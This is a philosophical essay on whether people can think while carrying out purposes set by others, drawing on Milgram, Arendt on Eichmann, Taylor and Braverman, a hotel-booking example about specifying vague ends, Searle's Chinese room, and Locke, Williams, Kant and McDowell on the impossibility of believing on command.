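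In *Obedience to Authority* (1974), Milgram attributed the results to what he called the agentic state, in which a person sees himself as an instrument for carrying out someone else's wishes. He feels responsible *to* the authority but no longer *for* what it tells him to do. (Milgram used "agent" in the sense of "estate agent", which is nearly the opposite of its meaning in philosophy.) He took the participants' distress as a sign that they had not fully entered the state. He may have been right, but a theory that can explain both calm and distress is difficult to test. Some of the book's figures are also awkward for the theory. When Milgram asked participants to divide the responsibility, those who had obeyed to the end gave the experimenter about the same share as those who had refused did. The obedient participants blamed themselves less mainly because they blamed the learner more.

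The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher argue instead that participants went on because they identified with the experimenter and believed his research was worthwhile, an explanation they call engaged followership. Part of their evidence comes from the set phrases the experimenter used to urge participants on. Only the last, "You have no other choice, you must go on", is plainly an order. When Jerry Burger repeated part of the experiment decades later, everyone who heard that phrase refused to continue. But only the most reluctant participants reached it, so this is weaker evidence than it looks. Haslam, Reicher and Megan Birney therefore gave different phrases to different people in a milder task, choosing insulting adjectives for increasingly likeable groups. Appeals to the needs of the research kept people going better than orders did.

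Haslam and Reicher's explanation of why people continued seems more plausible, although it is less clear that it accounts for the men who trembled and begged to stop. If it is correct, many of Milgram's participants had made the advancement of science their own purpose, at least for an hour, so they are poor examples of people serving a purpose imposed by someone else. If Milgram was correct, they stopped evaluating the purpose of the task but went on reading, judging and remembering. That would be some evidence that people can carry out a purpose competently without assessing it. Like the accountant, though, they kept their other purposes and could still reconsider them.

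### The feeling of being the author

People who have done harm under orders have a motive to say that they did not feel responsible. In *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain*, Caspar, Christensen and colleagues (2016) looked for a harder-to-fake measure of the sense of agency, the feeling of controlling one's actions and, through them, events in the world. Earlier research had found that people judge the time between an action and its result to be shorter when they move voluntarily than when something else moves them. Longer estimates under orders would therefore suggest a weaker sense of agency.

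Caspar and colleagues tested female students in pairs. One, the "agent", pressed a key, and a tone followed after 200, 500 or 800 milliseconds. She then wrote down her estimate of the delay. In the free-choice condition, she chose on each of sixty trials whether to earn five pence by harming her partner. For some pairs the harm was the loss of five pence, and for others it was a real and painful electric shock. In the coercive condition, the experimenter stood beside the agent and told her each time whether to harm her partner. The women later swapped roles, so both experienced being the victim.

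The average estimate was 370 milliseconds when the agents chose freely and 437 when they followed orders. Estimates did not clearly differ between orders to do harm and orders to refrain. Nor did estimates under orders differ significantly from those in a passive condition, in which the experimenter pressed the agent's finger down on the key. Caspar and colleagues suggest that people experience obedience as closer to passive movement than fully voluntary action is.

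A second experiment, with twenty participants in the analysis, produced similar averages of 366 and 424.5 milliseconds. Scalp recordings showed that the brain's early response to the tone was weaker under orders. Asked how responsible they had felt, the women gave average answers of 87 per cent for free choice, 35 per cent for following orders and 18 per cent for having a finger pressed down. They therefore felt a difference between following an order and being moved, even though their time estimates for the two were similar.

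The free-choice trials had always come before the coercive ones, so their order might have affected the results. Akyüz, Marien and colleagues (2024) varied the order in *Obedience induces agentic shifts by increasing the perceived time between own action*. They ran the study online with recorded instructions, no experimenter present and a fictitious victim. The perceived time averaged 348 milliseconds for free choices and 370 for forced ones, whichever came first. This difference is in the same direction as the earlier difference but only about a third as large. They did not check whether participants believed in the victim, and they point out that testing people at home probably added noise.

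Orders therefore seem to affect time estimates, but it is less certain what this effect means. *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* cites studies in which time seemed just as compressed when nobody had intended the action. *Arousal, interindividual differences and temporal binding* reports evidence that the compression depends on whether one event causes another. If so, the estimates may not measure a feeling of agency.

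Even if these measures do capture the sense of agency, that feeling does not depend simply on whether a person chose the purpose. *Only giving orders?* again found the effect of orders, but it also found that participants who gave commands had a weaker sense of agency, by the same measure, than people who chose freely and acted on the choice themselves. The commanders, too, had decided what would happen. In *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, civilians and officer cadets showed less sense of agency when they disobeyed an order than when they obeyed it. The statistical evidence for this is not strong, but anyone who treats the measure as an index of autonomy has to explain why disobeying should lower it.

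The women had to think to produce their estimates, whatever the estimates measure. In the coercive condition, each woman had to understand an order, find the right key, listen for the tone, judge a delay of a fraction of a second and write down a number. Caspar and colleagues excluded people whose estimates did not increase with the real delays, so everyone in the analysis was tracking time to some extent. The real delays averaged 500 milliseconds, and the women's average estimate was closer to that when they were following orders.

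A weak feeling of authorship is also common in ordinary thinking. Someone stuck on a crossword clue may find that the answer comes to her while she is washing up. She doesn't feel that she produced it, but she can hardly have got it without thinking. A gambler, by contrast, may feel that he is controlling the dice. The reduced response to the tone may mean that people under orders pay less attention to the results of their actions. That would matter a great deal morally, and it would be a change in what they think about.

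### Eichmann's thoughtlessness

Hannah Arendt seems to go further. In *Eichmann in Jerusalem* (1963), she reported on the trial of Adolf Eichmann, the SS officer who had organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps. His reliance on clichés struck her, and she connected it with "an inability to think". If she meant this literally, a man who gave himself over entirely to his superiors' purposes had stopped thinking, roughly as the exercise version predicts.

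Arendt meant that Eichmann could not think from another person's standpoint, as she explains in the same sentence, not that he had no thoughts. Elsewhere in the book she says that thoughtlessness is not the same as stupidity, and that Eichmann did two things well, organising and negotiating. She also says that he worked hard at his own advancement, so she credits him with at least one end of his own. Arranging timetables, bargaining with officials and planning his next promotion took a great deal of instrumental reasoning.

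Her later essay *Thinking and Moral Considerations* (1971) makes the special sense of the word explicit. Following Kant, she distinguishes thinking from knowing. Knowing aims at truth and produces results that people can use, while thinking is a search for meaning. Arendt's model for thinking is Socrates, who examined his opinions in a silent conversation with himself. Eichmann lacked this kind of examination, which covers a person's ends but also his clichés and his picture of other people. If "thinking" means examining what one is doing and why, then by definition nobody thinks without examining his purposes. This does not show whether someone who never examines them has beliefs, makes plans or draws conclusions.

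Arendt may also have been wrong about Eichmann himself. In *Eichmann Before Jerusalem*, the historian Bettina Stangneth uses interviews he gave to the journalist Willem Sassen in Argentina, before his capture, to argue that he was a committed Nazi who played the dull official in court. He told Sassen that he had been no ordinary recipient of orders, because that would have made him a fool, and that he had thought along with what he was doing. He was partly boasting to a sympathetic audience, though in Jerusalem he was also partly trying to avoid execution. If Stangneth is right, the murder of the Jews was Eichmann's own purpose as well as his superiors', so he is not a good example of someone who acted without a purpose of his own.

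Even in Arendt's account, Eichmann had thought about his own position. During the trial he claimed to have lived by Kant's moral teaching, and when a judge questioned him, he gave a roughly correct version of the categorical imperative, Kant's rule that one should act only on principles that could be laws for everyone. He said that he had stopped living by Kant's principles once he was put in charge of carrying out the Final Solution, that he had known this at the time, and that he had consoled himself with the thought that he was no longer master of his own deeds.

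## Workers who carry out another person's plan

Eichmann's excuse, that he was no longer master of his own deeds, relied on a division that people in most workplaces take for granted, in which one person decides what the work is for and another does it. An architect decides what a building will be like, and a bricklayer lays the bricks. Usually nobody threatens the bricklayer or asks him to do anything wicked.

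Whether this division can ever be complete matters to the necessity thesis. If it can, a person could in principle spend his whole life on purposes that other people had fully settled, and if he thought while doing so, that would count against the exercise version. But if carrying out a purpose always involves deciding part of it, then everyone who does a job well has set some ends, and a defender of the exercise version can cite employees, and perhaps slaves, as evidence.

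### Master craftsmen and manual workers

In the *Metaphysics*, Aristotle ranks the master craftsman above the manual worker because the master knows why things happen, while the worker knows only that they do. He compares manual workers to lifeless things that "act without knowing what they do", as fire does when it burns. The only difference he mentions is that fire acts by nature and workers act from habit.

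The "why" here is mainly the cause, so Aristotle need not be saying that labourers don't think. In his example from medicine, a man with experience has noticed that a certain treatment helped Callias, Socrates and several others when they were ill. A man who has mastered the art knows that it helps everyone of a certain constitution who has a burning fever, and he knows why. The man with experience lacks the theory, but he knows what the treatment is for, since he gives it to Callias to make him better.

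Aristotle says that experienced people succeed more often than people who have theory without experience, because a doctor treats a particular patient, such as Callias, and has to recognise what is wrong with him. Aristotle's comparison of labourers to fire is therefore unfair by his own standards. It is also odd to call a labourer's habit lifeless when, unlike fire, he had to learn what he does.

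In the next chapter, Aristotle says that the most authoritative science is the science of what end each thing must be done for, and that the wise man should give orders and not take them. This is a view about who ought to be in charge, and it leaves open how much the people below him must understand or decide in order to do what he wants.

### What Taylor moved to the planning room

The American Marxist Harry Braverman, in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), asked what makes the division possible. He had worked as a coppersmith before he became a publisher, and he disliked what had happened to skilled trades. In *Introduction*, which opens a journal issue for the book's fiftieth anniversary, Anderson, Ling and Brophy (2026) write that his influence has grown considerably over the decades.

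Braverman starts from a remark of Karl Marx's. A bee builds cells that would shame many architects, but even the worst architect raises his building in imagination before he raises it in reality. Animals, on Braverman's account, work by instinct. He describes a pair of South African weaverbirds whose descendants spent five generations under canaries, without seeing another weaverbird or the usual materials. When the sixth generation got the right materials, they built a perfect nest, down to the knot of horsehair at its base. In creatures like these, the thing that directs the work cannot come apart from the work, so a spider cannot depute its web to another spider. A human plan exists as a thought before anyone acts on it. "The idea as conceived by one may be executed by another", and Braverman calls this the separation of conception and execution. (Sheepdogs make the contrast less tidy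 than he would like.)

He thought that employers had used this fact to reduce workers almost to the level of animals. But his own argument suggests that these workers still differ from animals. A bricklayer can build a wall from someone else's drawing, while a spider cannot take over another spider's plan because it has no way of understanding one.

Braverman's main example is Frederick Taylor, an engineer who had been a machinist and then a gang boss in a Philadelphia steelworks. In *Principles of Scientific Management*, Taylor (1911) admits that foremen and superintendents knew far less than their workmen combined. Good conventional managers therefore left it to the men to find the best way of doing a job. Taylor wanted managers to collect the men's knowledge, turn it into rules, and do the planning themselves in a separate room. Each workman would receive written instructions, drawn up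 at least a day ahead, on what to do, how to do it and how long it should take.

A machinist cutting steel on a lathe had to choose the speed, the depth of the cut, the shape of the tool, whether to use a coolant, and so on. According to Braverman, Taylor ran between 30,000 and 50,000 tests over twenty-six years to find the best combinations of twelve such variables. He put the results into a kind of slide rule. His machinists then had to follow instructions based on these results instead of relying on their own experience.

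Taylor took away the machinist's choice of means, and this clearly removed some of his thinking. But the machinist had never decided what the part was for or who would profit from it. Like the accountant, he had been thinking hard about a task whose purpose was someone else's long before the slide rule was introduced.

In Taylor's account, his most famous workman had even less to decide. A gang at the Bethlehem Steel Company was loading bars of pig iron, each weighing about 92 pounds, onto railway cars at an average of 12½ long tons per man per day. Taylor calculated that a first-class man could load 47½, or more than 1,100 bars. He picked a man he calls Schmidt and offered him $1.85 a day instead of $1.15. All day a supervisor with a watch told Schmidt when to pick up a bar and walk and when to sit and rest, and by half past five he had loaded his 47½ tons. The historians Charles Wrege and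 Amedeo Perroni later checked the story against other records and concluded that Taylor had invented much of it, so it is mainly evidence of how he wanted men to work.

Taylor calls Schmidt mentally sluggish and says that an intelligent gorilla could be trained to do the work better than any man. But he also reports that Schmidt had managed to buy a small plot of land on his old wage and was building the walls of a house on it before and after work. Taylor chose him for this reason, because he needed someone who would compare the new wage of $1.85 with the old one of $1.15 and think of what he could do with the difference.

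Taylor's complaints about workmen who resisted him are some of the best evidence that people keep thinking while they carry out other people's plans. In passages Braverman quotes, Taylor says that almost every competent workman spends considerable time "studying just how slowly he can work" while convincing his employer that he is going at a good pace. When Taylor forced up the pace in his machine shop, men broke their machines on purpose to persuade the owners that he was overloading the equipment. He conceded that the men had judged their interests correctly, because employers tended to cut piece rates once output rose, and told them he would do the same in their place.

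Braverman writes that under this system a workshop operates like a hand, which a distant brain watches and corrects. The comparison is inexact because a hand doesn't need to understand anything. *The Principles of Scientific Management* provides for special foremen, whom Taylor also calls teachers, to make sure that workmen "both understand and carry out" their written instructions.

The management writer Peter Drucker argued in 1954 that even if we can distinguish planning from doing, different people need not do them. Braverman mocks him because he went on to recommend only simple planning for the lowliest jobs, and not too much of it, but Drucker's logical point is still a good one. Similarly, when a firm gives one man the title of planner and another the title of workman, the planner may not do all of the planning. Trade unions have long exploited this by having their members "work to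 rule", which means doing exactly what the written instructions require and nothing else. The business often slows sharply as a result.

### Vague ends

Instructions may be incomplete because the planner was careless or had no time. A deeper reason, given by the philosophers Aurel Kolnai and David Wiggins, is that the planner's own goal is often too vague to determine what would achieve it.

Aristotle claims that we deliberate about means and not about ends. A doctor, he says, does not deliberate about whether to heal. Kolnai disagreed in a 1962 paper, *Deliberation is of Ends*, and Cammack (2013), in *Aristotle's Denial of Deliberation about Ends*, cites him for the view that ends are all we choose. There is some sense in this view. If a man's end is fixed and nothing else is at stake, finding the best means is a technical problem, like finding the shortest route on a map. He has something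 to deliberate about when the shortest route would also cost him money, or take him past someone he has promised to visit. Then he is weighing one end against another, even though he would say he was only deciding how to get there.

Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, points out that the Greek phrase usually translated as "means" covers two different relations. In the first, we know what we want and look for something that will cause it, as when we look for a drug to relieve pain. In the second, something serves an end by being part of it, or by being what achieving it consists in. Someone who wants an interesting holiday, for example, has only a vague description of what he wants. He has to work out what would count as an interesting holiday for him, given his health, his budget and his wife's tastes. If he decides to walk along Hadrian's Wall, the walk will itself be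 the holiday rather than a cause of it. Working out what would count as the end is specification, and Wiggins thinks that a great deal of practical reasoning consists of it.

Large organisations also have to decide what a goal means before they can work out how to achieve it. *Specificationism* (Millgram, 2012) opens with Aramis, a futuristic transport system on which French government bodies and their main contractor spent about half a billion francs in the 1970s and 1980s. An enthusiastic description in the paper calls it "the niftiest of all". Nobody can work out the cheapest way to build the niftiest transport system until somebody decides what the system should do.

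Cammack denies that Aristotle agreed with any of this. She argues that if we count deciding what an end amounts to as deliberation about means, we erase the distinction he was drawing. Aristotle did think people could reason about what happiness consists in, but he used other verbs for it, such as "search for" and "define". He kept "deliberate" for matters within our power, and in her view he thought our ends come from nature, not individual choice. She may well be right about Aristotle, but whether we call the activity deliberation or definition makes little difference here, since someone still has to do it before the work can go ahead.

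Another doubt is whether people can specify an end *rationally* or whether they just pick something. In *Specifying ends*, Henry Richardson (1994) imagines an opponent who grants that we can deliberate about ends but denies that we can do so rationally, which would make Richardson's victory purely verbal. His dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, had already proposed that a specification is rational if it fits well. Roughly, the walk along Hadrian's Wall is a reasonable choice if it suits the other things the man cares about, and a poor one if he hates walking.

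### A clerk books a hotel

Kolnai and Wiggins mostly considered people who specify their own ends. An invented example shows what happens when one person gives another a vague end to pursue.

An employer tells his clerk to book him a good, cheap hotel near Thursday's meeting. She finds three that are equally comfortable. One costs 90 euros and is 3 kilometres from the meeting, one costs 140 euros and is 1 kilometre away, and one costs 180 euros and is 0.2 kilometres away. He hasn't told her how much more he would pay to be closer, so his instructions don't settle which one she should book. If she can't reach him, she will have to decide herself.

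Now suppose he had given her a complete scoring rule: "Add 30 euros to the price for each kilometre, and book whichever hotel has the lowest total." The totals are 180, 170 and 186 euros, so she books the hotel that costs 140. She may dislike the rule, but she has nothing left to decide. (Programmers give some computer programs a scoring rule of this kind, which they call a reward function.)

The choice of hotel depends on the number in the rule. If a kilometre is worth *v* euros, the totals are 90 + 3*v*, 140 + *v* and 180 + 0.2*v*. The cheapest hotel has the lowest total when *v* is below 25, the middle one when *v* is between 25 and 50, and the nearest when *v* is above 50.

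| Hotel | Total at 20 euros per km | Total at 30 euros per km | Total at 60 euros per km |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 euros, 3 km | **150** | 180 | 270 |
| 140 euros, 1 km | 160 | **170** | 200 |
| 180 euros, 0.2 km | 184 | 186 | **192** |

Without the rule, the clerk must take some view about *v* to choose a hotel based on cost and distance, even if she has never thought of *v* as a number. If she books the middle one because it seems a fair compromise, she has in effect decided that a kilometre is worth between 25 and 50 euros to her employer.

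A purpose can be fully separated from its execution only if it ranks all the outcomes that the person carrying it out must choose between. Then she only needs to find out what her options would lead to and apply the ranking. If the purpose leaves two of these outcomes unranked, whatever makes her pick one of them partly sets the purpose.

The condition requires the employer to rank only the outcomes that actually come up. If there had been a fourth hotel, just as comfortable, at 80 euros and 0.1 kilometres, it would have beaten the others on both price and distance, so the original vague order would have been enough. A tie also counts as a ranking, but only if the employer has compared the options. If he has considered two hotels and doesn't mind which he gets, she can toss a coin without deciding anything on his behalf.

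In another way the condition is more demanding, because the clerk rarely knows exactly what will happen. Suppose the middle hotel can't confirm a room until the evening, when the cheapest will be full. If she waits, she has an even chance of getting the middle one, and otherwise she will have to take the most expensive. She knows that her employer ranks the middle hotel first, the cheapest second and the most expensive last, but she can't tell from this whether to take the cheapest now or wait. The totals help only if he is also willing to go by averages. Waiting then scores 178, the average of 170 and 186, which narrowly beats the cheapest hotel's 180. He would have to rank the risks as well as the hotels to leave her nothing to decide.

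Nobody gives a clerk instructions like that, and for larger purposes doing so may be impossible. Wiggins thought that the concerns people bring to a situation compete with one another and don't form a complete, consistent system that could be written down in advance. Even the scoring rule could pick a bad room. A 60-euro room 1 kilometre away, above a nightclub, would score 90 and win easily unless the employer had remembered to account for noise.

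Even a complete rule leaves the clerk with some thinking to do. She has to search for hotels, read a map, notice that one price excludes tax, and do the sums. The accountant does the same kind of thinking. Schmidt's job was very different, because Taylor tried to leave him nothing to work out. So one person can set the purpose of a task entirely, and another can still have to think to carry it out.

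### Choosing on someone else's behalf

A defender of the exercise version might argue that most orders are vague, so most people who follow them help to set the ends they serve. If so, the workers offered as counterexamples were setting ends too.

An obvious objection is that the clerk isn't choosing an end of her own, because she can aim at whatever her employer would prefer. She books the expensive hotel if he takes taxis everywhere and never looks at a bill, and the cheap one if he once complained about the price of a sandwich. She is answering a factual question about another person, and her own feelings about walking don't affect the answer.

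This description is sometimes accurate, but it assumes that her employer already has a preference for her to discover. He may never have weighed price against walking distance. If she reached him, he would make up his mind on the phone, and his answer might well depend on whether she mentioned the price or the walk first. "What he would prefer" is also ambiguous, since it could mean what he would say now, in a warm office, or what he would say on Thursday morning, in the rain with a suitcase. At some point she will run out of facts about him and have to decide for herself.

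Still, she is settling the content of *his* purpose. She doesn't come to want him to have a short walk for its own sake, just as a translator who chooses between two readings of an ambiguous line doesn't become the author of the poem. Her own purpose may be to do her job properly, or just to get home by six. The objection therefore succeeds against the exercise version, but it doesn't show that a vague purpose can be separated from its execution.

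The hotel example gives the capacity version a little more support. To guess well, the clerk has to ask which choice would fit the rest of what her employer cares about, and Richardson thinks that people specify their own ends in much the same way. It would be strange if she could do this for him but not at all for herself. So people who are good at following vague orders probably have much of the ability that the capacity version requires. This reasoning doesn't apply to someone with complete instructions, because he never has to use that ability in his work.

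### The man in the Chinese room

The American philosopher John Searle described such a person in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), though for a different purpose. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room with a lot of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in more Chinese characters. The man looks up their shapes in the rulebook, which tells him which characters to pass out in return. He doesn't know that the characters coming in are stories and questions about those stories, or that the ones he passes out are answers. The rules are so good, and he follows them so well, that his answers look like a native speaker's to the people outside.

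Searle used the case to argue that running a computer program is not enough for understanding. The man does everything a computer would do with the same program, yet he understands no Chinese. The case is also useful for thinking about work, because the man knows about as little of his job's purpose as a worker can. The accountant knew she was keeping a criminal's books, and Schmidt could see the railway car filling up, but the man in the room doesn't know that he is answering anybody.

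The man in John Searle's Chinese room doesn't know what his task is for, but he is still thinking. He has to read the English rules, tell unfamiliar shapes apart, keep his place, and notice when he has copied something wrongly. Aristotle compared manual workers to fire, which burns without knowing what it does, and he would probably have said the same of this man. But fire doesn't follow instructions or notice mistakes. A worker can therefore think about a task without knowing its purpose, let alone having chosen that purpose.

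His ignorance does change what he thinks about. In one of Searle's examples, a customer in a restaurant orders a hamburger, gets it burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. When the man in the room is asked in Chinese whether the customer ate the hamburger, he hands back the correct answer without thinking about hamburgers. The clerk was at least thinking about hotels, since she had to find the outcome that ranked highest under her scoring rule. The man never has to compare outcomes because he follows rules for each step. Whoever wrote the rulebook did that for him, and must have known what the answers were for.

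Like the accountant, the man presumably has ends of his own outside his work, so his case doesn't refute even the exercise version. A stronger test, which Searle doesn't propose, would be someone who had never done anything except follow such rules.

The best-known answer to Searle is the systems reply, which grants that the man doesn't understand Chinese but holds that the whole system of man, rulebook and paper does. Searle responded that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. Defenders of the reply answer that his head might then contain a second understander whose thoughts are not available to him. They have a point, since the man's ignorance doesn't automatically settle what the whole system understands. But both sides agree that the man understands the English rules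 and applies them to shapes whose meaning he doesn't know.

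## People ordered to believe something

The orders discussed so far have all been orders to do something. The robber wanted the safe open and Taylor wanted the pig iron on the railway car, and neither cared much what anybody believed. An order to believe something is different, and one of the best-known arguments that thinkers must be free starts from that difference.

The most famous example is in George Orwell's novel *1984* (1949). An official called O'Brien has strapped Winston Smith to a bed and controls his pain with a dial. O'Brien holds up four fingers and asks how many there are if the ruling Party says there are five. Winston says four. O'Brien turns up the pain until Winston screams that there are five, but O'Brien is not satisfied, because he can tell that Winston is lying. Winston then says that he is trying to see five and would if he could. He has already confessed to murdering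 his wife, who is alive, so he will evidently say or sign anything, but he cannot believe that there are five fingers even when he wants to.

### Why a threat is no reason to believe

John Locke made the same point about religion in *A Letter Concerning Toleration* (1689). Christian rulers had long punished people for worshipping in the wrong way. According to Goldie's *Locke on Religious Toleration*, they relied on St Augustine's reading of a line in Luke's Gospel, "compel them to come in". Locke answered that a ruler has only outward force, whereas faith requires inward persuasion, and that force cannot compel the human understanding to believe anything. He added that a man could not make his faith follow another person's dictates even if he wished to, which suggests that Winston's problem is not stubbornness.

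The clerk's case helps to explain why. When the robber tells her to open the safe or be shot, the threat gives her a reason to open it, because doing so would keep her alive. Now suppose he tells her to believe that the safe is empty or be shot. Believing this would also keep her alive, so she has a reason to want the belief. But the gun has no bearing on what is in the safe, and she saw the money go in that morning. She can say that the safe is empty, and even behave as if it were, but the threat gives her no reason to think it true.

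People do believe things because someone tells them to. Raz's walker may believe that the path is on the left just because her mountain guide says so. But the guide's word is evidence, since he knows the mountain and would probably have said something else if the path were on the right. O'Brien would have demanded that Winston see five fingers whenever the Party wanted five, so his demand is no evidence of how many he is holding up. Locke distinguishes pressing a man with arguments from pressing him with penalties, and a penalty for doubting the guide would not make his directions more reliable.

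Locke was describing how the understanding works. Bernard Williams, an English moral philosopher, argued in *Deciding to Believe* (1973) that it could not have worked otherwise. *Descartes and the Voluntariness of Belief* (2002) explains that Williams regarded our inability to blush at will as an accident of human nature. One can imagine creatures who are able to. Belief is different because beliefs aim at truth, and to believe something is to take it to be true. If Winston could acquire a belief simply by willing it, he could acquire it whether or not it was true, and he would know this. Afterwards he would have to think both that there were five fingers and that he thought so only because he had decided to. Williams held that nobody fully aware of having done this could regard the result as a belief.

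This argument has had many critics. It works only if the person remembers what he did, and someone might acquire a belief at will and immediately forget how he got it. *Believing at Will Is Possible* (2015) defends an exception even for people who remember, when the belief makes itself true. A nervous speaker, for instance, might know that she will stay calm if she believes she will, so she can adopt the belief without disregarding the truth. Neither point helps Winston, because the number of O'Brien's fingers does not depend on what Winston thinks, and he remembers why he is trying to see five.

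People also talk about "deciding" that a price is fair or that it is going to rain. They mean that they have reached a conclusion by thinking about the price or looking at the clouds.

### Kant's argument from judgement

Kant used a similar observation about judgement to argue that any rational being with a will must think of itself as free. The argument takes up only a few sentences in the third chapter of his *Groundwork for the Metaphysic of Morals* (1785):

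1. A rational being with a will has a reason that is practical, meaning that it can guide what the being does.
2. No reason could knowingly let something outside it settle its judgements. The person would then put the result down to an impulse, not to his reason, so he would not regard it as his own judgement.
3. Reason must therefore regard itself as the author of its own principles, independent of outside influences.
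4. The will of a rational being is its reason applied to action.
5. A rational being must therefore regard its will as free too.

The second step is close to Williams's point. Suppose someone convinces the accountant that she wrote down 4,310 as a total only because a hypnotist had planted the number in her mind. She cannot simply go on believing it. She has to add up the column again, and if she gets 4,310, she now believes it because of the addition.

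The independence that Kant requires still allows reasoners to respond to things outside them, as they constantly do to what they see and hear. Reath (2019), in *Autonomy and the Idea of Freedom*, takes Kant to mean that a person who judges must see himself as correctly applying the standards for that kind of question, without anything irrelevant affecting the result. He may be mistaken, since bias often affects people without their noticing. But he can't think that bias has settled the matter and still regard his judgement as sound.

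A person can be the "author" of these standards without inventing them. On Reath's reading, the standards come from the nature of the reasoning itself, so someone adding up a column cannot choose different ones. Reath is unsure whether Kant's argument requires that someone could have judged otherwise in exactly the same circumstances.

The last two steps, which move from judgement to the will, are much harder to defend, as some of Kant's most sympathetic readers have said. Reath reports that Dieter Henrich called the freedom involved in judging "logical freedom" and argued that Kant could not simply infer a free will from it. Henry Allison suggests that Kant took seriously the possibility that instinct governs everything we do and that our impression of choosing is an illusion. A being whose actions were all governed by instinct could still assess evidence well.

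Kant separated reason from freedom elsewhere too. *The value of autonomy and the foundations of ethics*, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, quotes lectures he gave in 1784, while he was writing the *Groundwork*. In them he said that rational beings are ends in themselves "not because they have reason, but because they have freedom". This would be an odd thing to say if having reason obviously guaranteed having freedom.

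Korsgaard thinks Kant came closer to the truth a few years later in the *Critique of Practical Reason*, where he argued from morality to freedom instead of from freedom to morality. If that order is right, the case for a free will begins with a being's awareness of moral demands, so it would not apply to a thinker without that awareness.

### McDowell on making up one's mind

The philosopher John McDowell defends a version of Kant's claim about judgement that does not depend on the step to the will. In a lecture published in *Reason and Nature* (2000), he starts from the idea that an activity counts as thinking only if it can be correct or incorrect, depending on how things are. He says that to understand what a concept is, we have to look first at its use in judgements. To judge is to make up one's mind about how things are, which McDowell calls "an exercise of responsible freedom". If a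 bank analyst judges that a company is insolvent, her colleagues can ask for her reasons, and she ought to change her mind if the reasons turn out to be bad.

Winston protests that he can't help seeing what is in front of his eyes, and McDowell would agree that how things look to a person is not up to her. In McDowell's view, what Winston sees already involves his concepts of a finger and of the number four, but he isn't exercising them, and he is responsible only for what he concludes. If he learned that O'Brien was using a mirror, the hand might look the same, but he would have a reason to stop judging that it was holding up four fingers.

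David Owens objects that this is at best a modest kind of freedom. A man who sees four fingers in good light does not choose between judging that there are four and judging that there are five. *The Freedom of Judging* accepts the objection if freedom means choosing between alternatives, but proposes that the freedom of judgement is instead a form of autonomy. This concession makes McDowell harder to use in support of the necessity thesis, because if a judgement can be free without being a choice, the freedom a being needs in order to judge does not require it to choose anything, including its final ends.

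### The hired analyst

Suppose a bank tells its analyst to work out whether a shipping company can repay a 40 million euro loan in three years. The company has 12 million in cash and should make 9 million a year, which comes to 39 million by then, so she answers no. She did not choose the question and has no interest in ships. She would have worked just as hard on a company in another industry.

Her manager was hoping for a yes. He could give the company a fourth year, and it would then have 48 million, but that would be a different question. He could tell her to assume that it will make 10 million a year. She would get 42 million and report that the company could repay the loan *if* it made that much, without having to believe that it will. He could show her a signed contract that will bring in another 2 million before the loan is due, and she would change her mind because she would now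 expect 41 million. Or he could order her to write "yes", and she might do it to keep her job. But as long as she has the original figures and can still add, she will think the answer is no.

The manager can decide what the analyst's work is for and change it whenever he likes, but he cannot decide what she concludes in the same way, even though he is paying for her conclusion. She needs independent judgement, the ability to assess for oneself what is true and what follows from what. This is different from autonomy of purpose. Like the accountant, she presumably has both, so her case doesn't refute the necessity thesis. But she uses only independent judgement to answer the bank's question, and Kant's remarks about judgement and McDowell's account of concepts support only the claim that thinking requires independent judgement.

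The criminal who employs the accountant relies on the same distinction. He can make her write false totals for the tax office, but she has to know the true ones in order to disguise them. If he also made her believe the false totals, she could no longer do the job.

Independent judgement and autonomy of purpose seem to overlap when people judge what is worth pursuing. If independent judgement covers every question, it covers this one, and someone who can judge whether her own ends are worth pursuing has a large part of autonomy of purpose. This seems a more promising way than Kant's to get from judging to choosing ends. But it assumes that there are truths about final ends, which Hume denied. It also assumes that a thinker must be able to consider every subject, when plenty of people think well about accounts and have no idea how to think about chemistry. And someone may judge an end to be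 worthless and still be unable to give it up, as many addicts are.

### Is truth an end that thinkers choose?

A Kantian can also deny that judging is so different from aiming at something. The analyst is trying to get the answer right, and if she did not care whether 39 million was correct, she would only be producing numbers. Reath says that anyone who judges is committed to judging correctly. On this view, every thinker has at least one end, truth. Truth can't be only the bank's end, because the analyst herself has to be guided by it at every step, so she must have adopted it.

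If this is right, it supports the ownership version, because truth would be one of the analyst's own ends. It supports the exercise version only if she *chose* truth as an end, and she probably didn't. If aiming at truth is part of what belief is, as Williams thought, then a being with any beliefs already has this aim without having chosen it. It is also hard to see how a being could choose the aim in the first place, since preferring truth to comfort would require beliefs about what each was like, and in having those beliefs it would already be aiming at truth. The aim could have come from nature or upbringing instead. Kant also held that setting ends is the mark of humanity, but that claim is separate from what he says here about judging.

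People do choose whether to look into a question and when to stop. A man who fears bad news may leave a letter from the hospital unopened for a week. But he has decided not to find out about his health, which is different from deciding what to believe about it, and if he opens the letter he will probably believe what it says. Many of these choices also serve some further purpose. The analyst checks her figures twice because the loan is large, and would check only once if it were small.

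Truth is probably not always an end in the ordinary sense. The half-awake woman who hears rain on the roof is not pursuing anything when she comes to believe it is raining. Her belief is correct only if it is raining, but a standard can apply to a belief without anyone trying to meet it. If belief requires only that such a standard apply, then the fact that beliefs can be correct or incorrect does not show that a thinker needs any ends, and it does not support even the ownership version.

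### How indoctrination works

Governments and sects do change what people believe, often by force, which looks like a problem for Locke. Jonas Proast, a clergyman at Oxford, raised it in 1690. He agreed that force cannot produce belief directly but thought it could do so indirectly, by making people consider arguments they would otherwise ignore. A fine for missing church may get a man to sit through a sermon, which he may then find convincing. A censor who burns the other side's books can have a similar effect. In both cases force changes what a person hears or reads, and he forms the belief by thinking about it.

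Proast's point is a good objection to Locke's case for toleration, since a ruler might be content with indirect methods. But it does not show that anyone can believe something just because they are ordered to.

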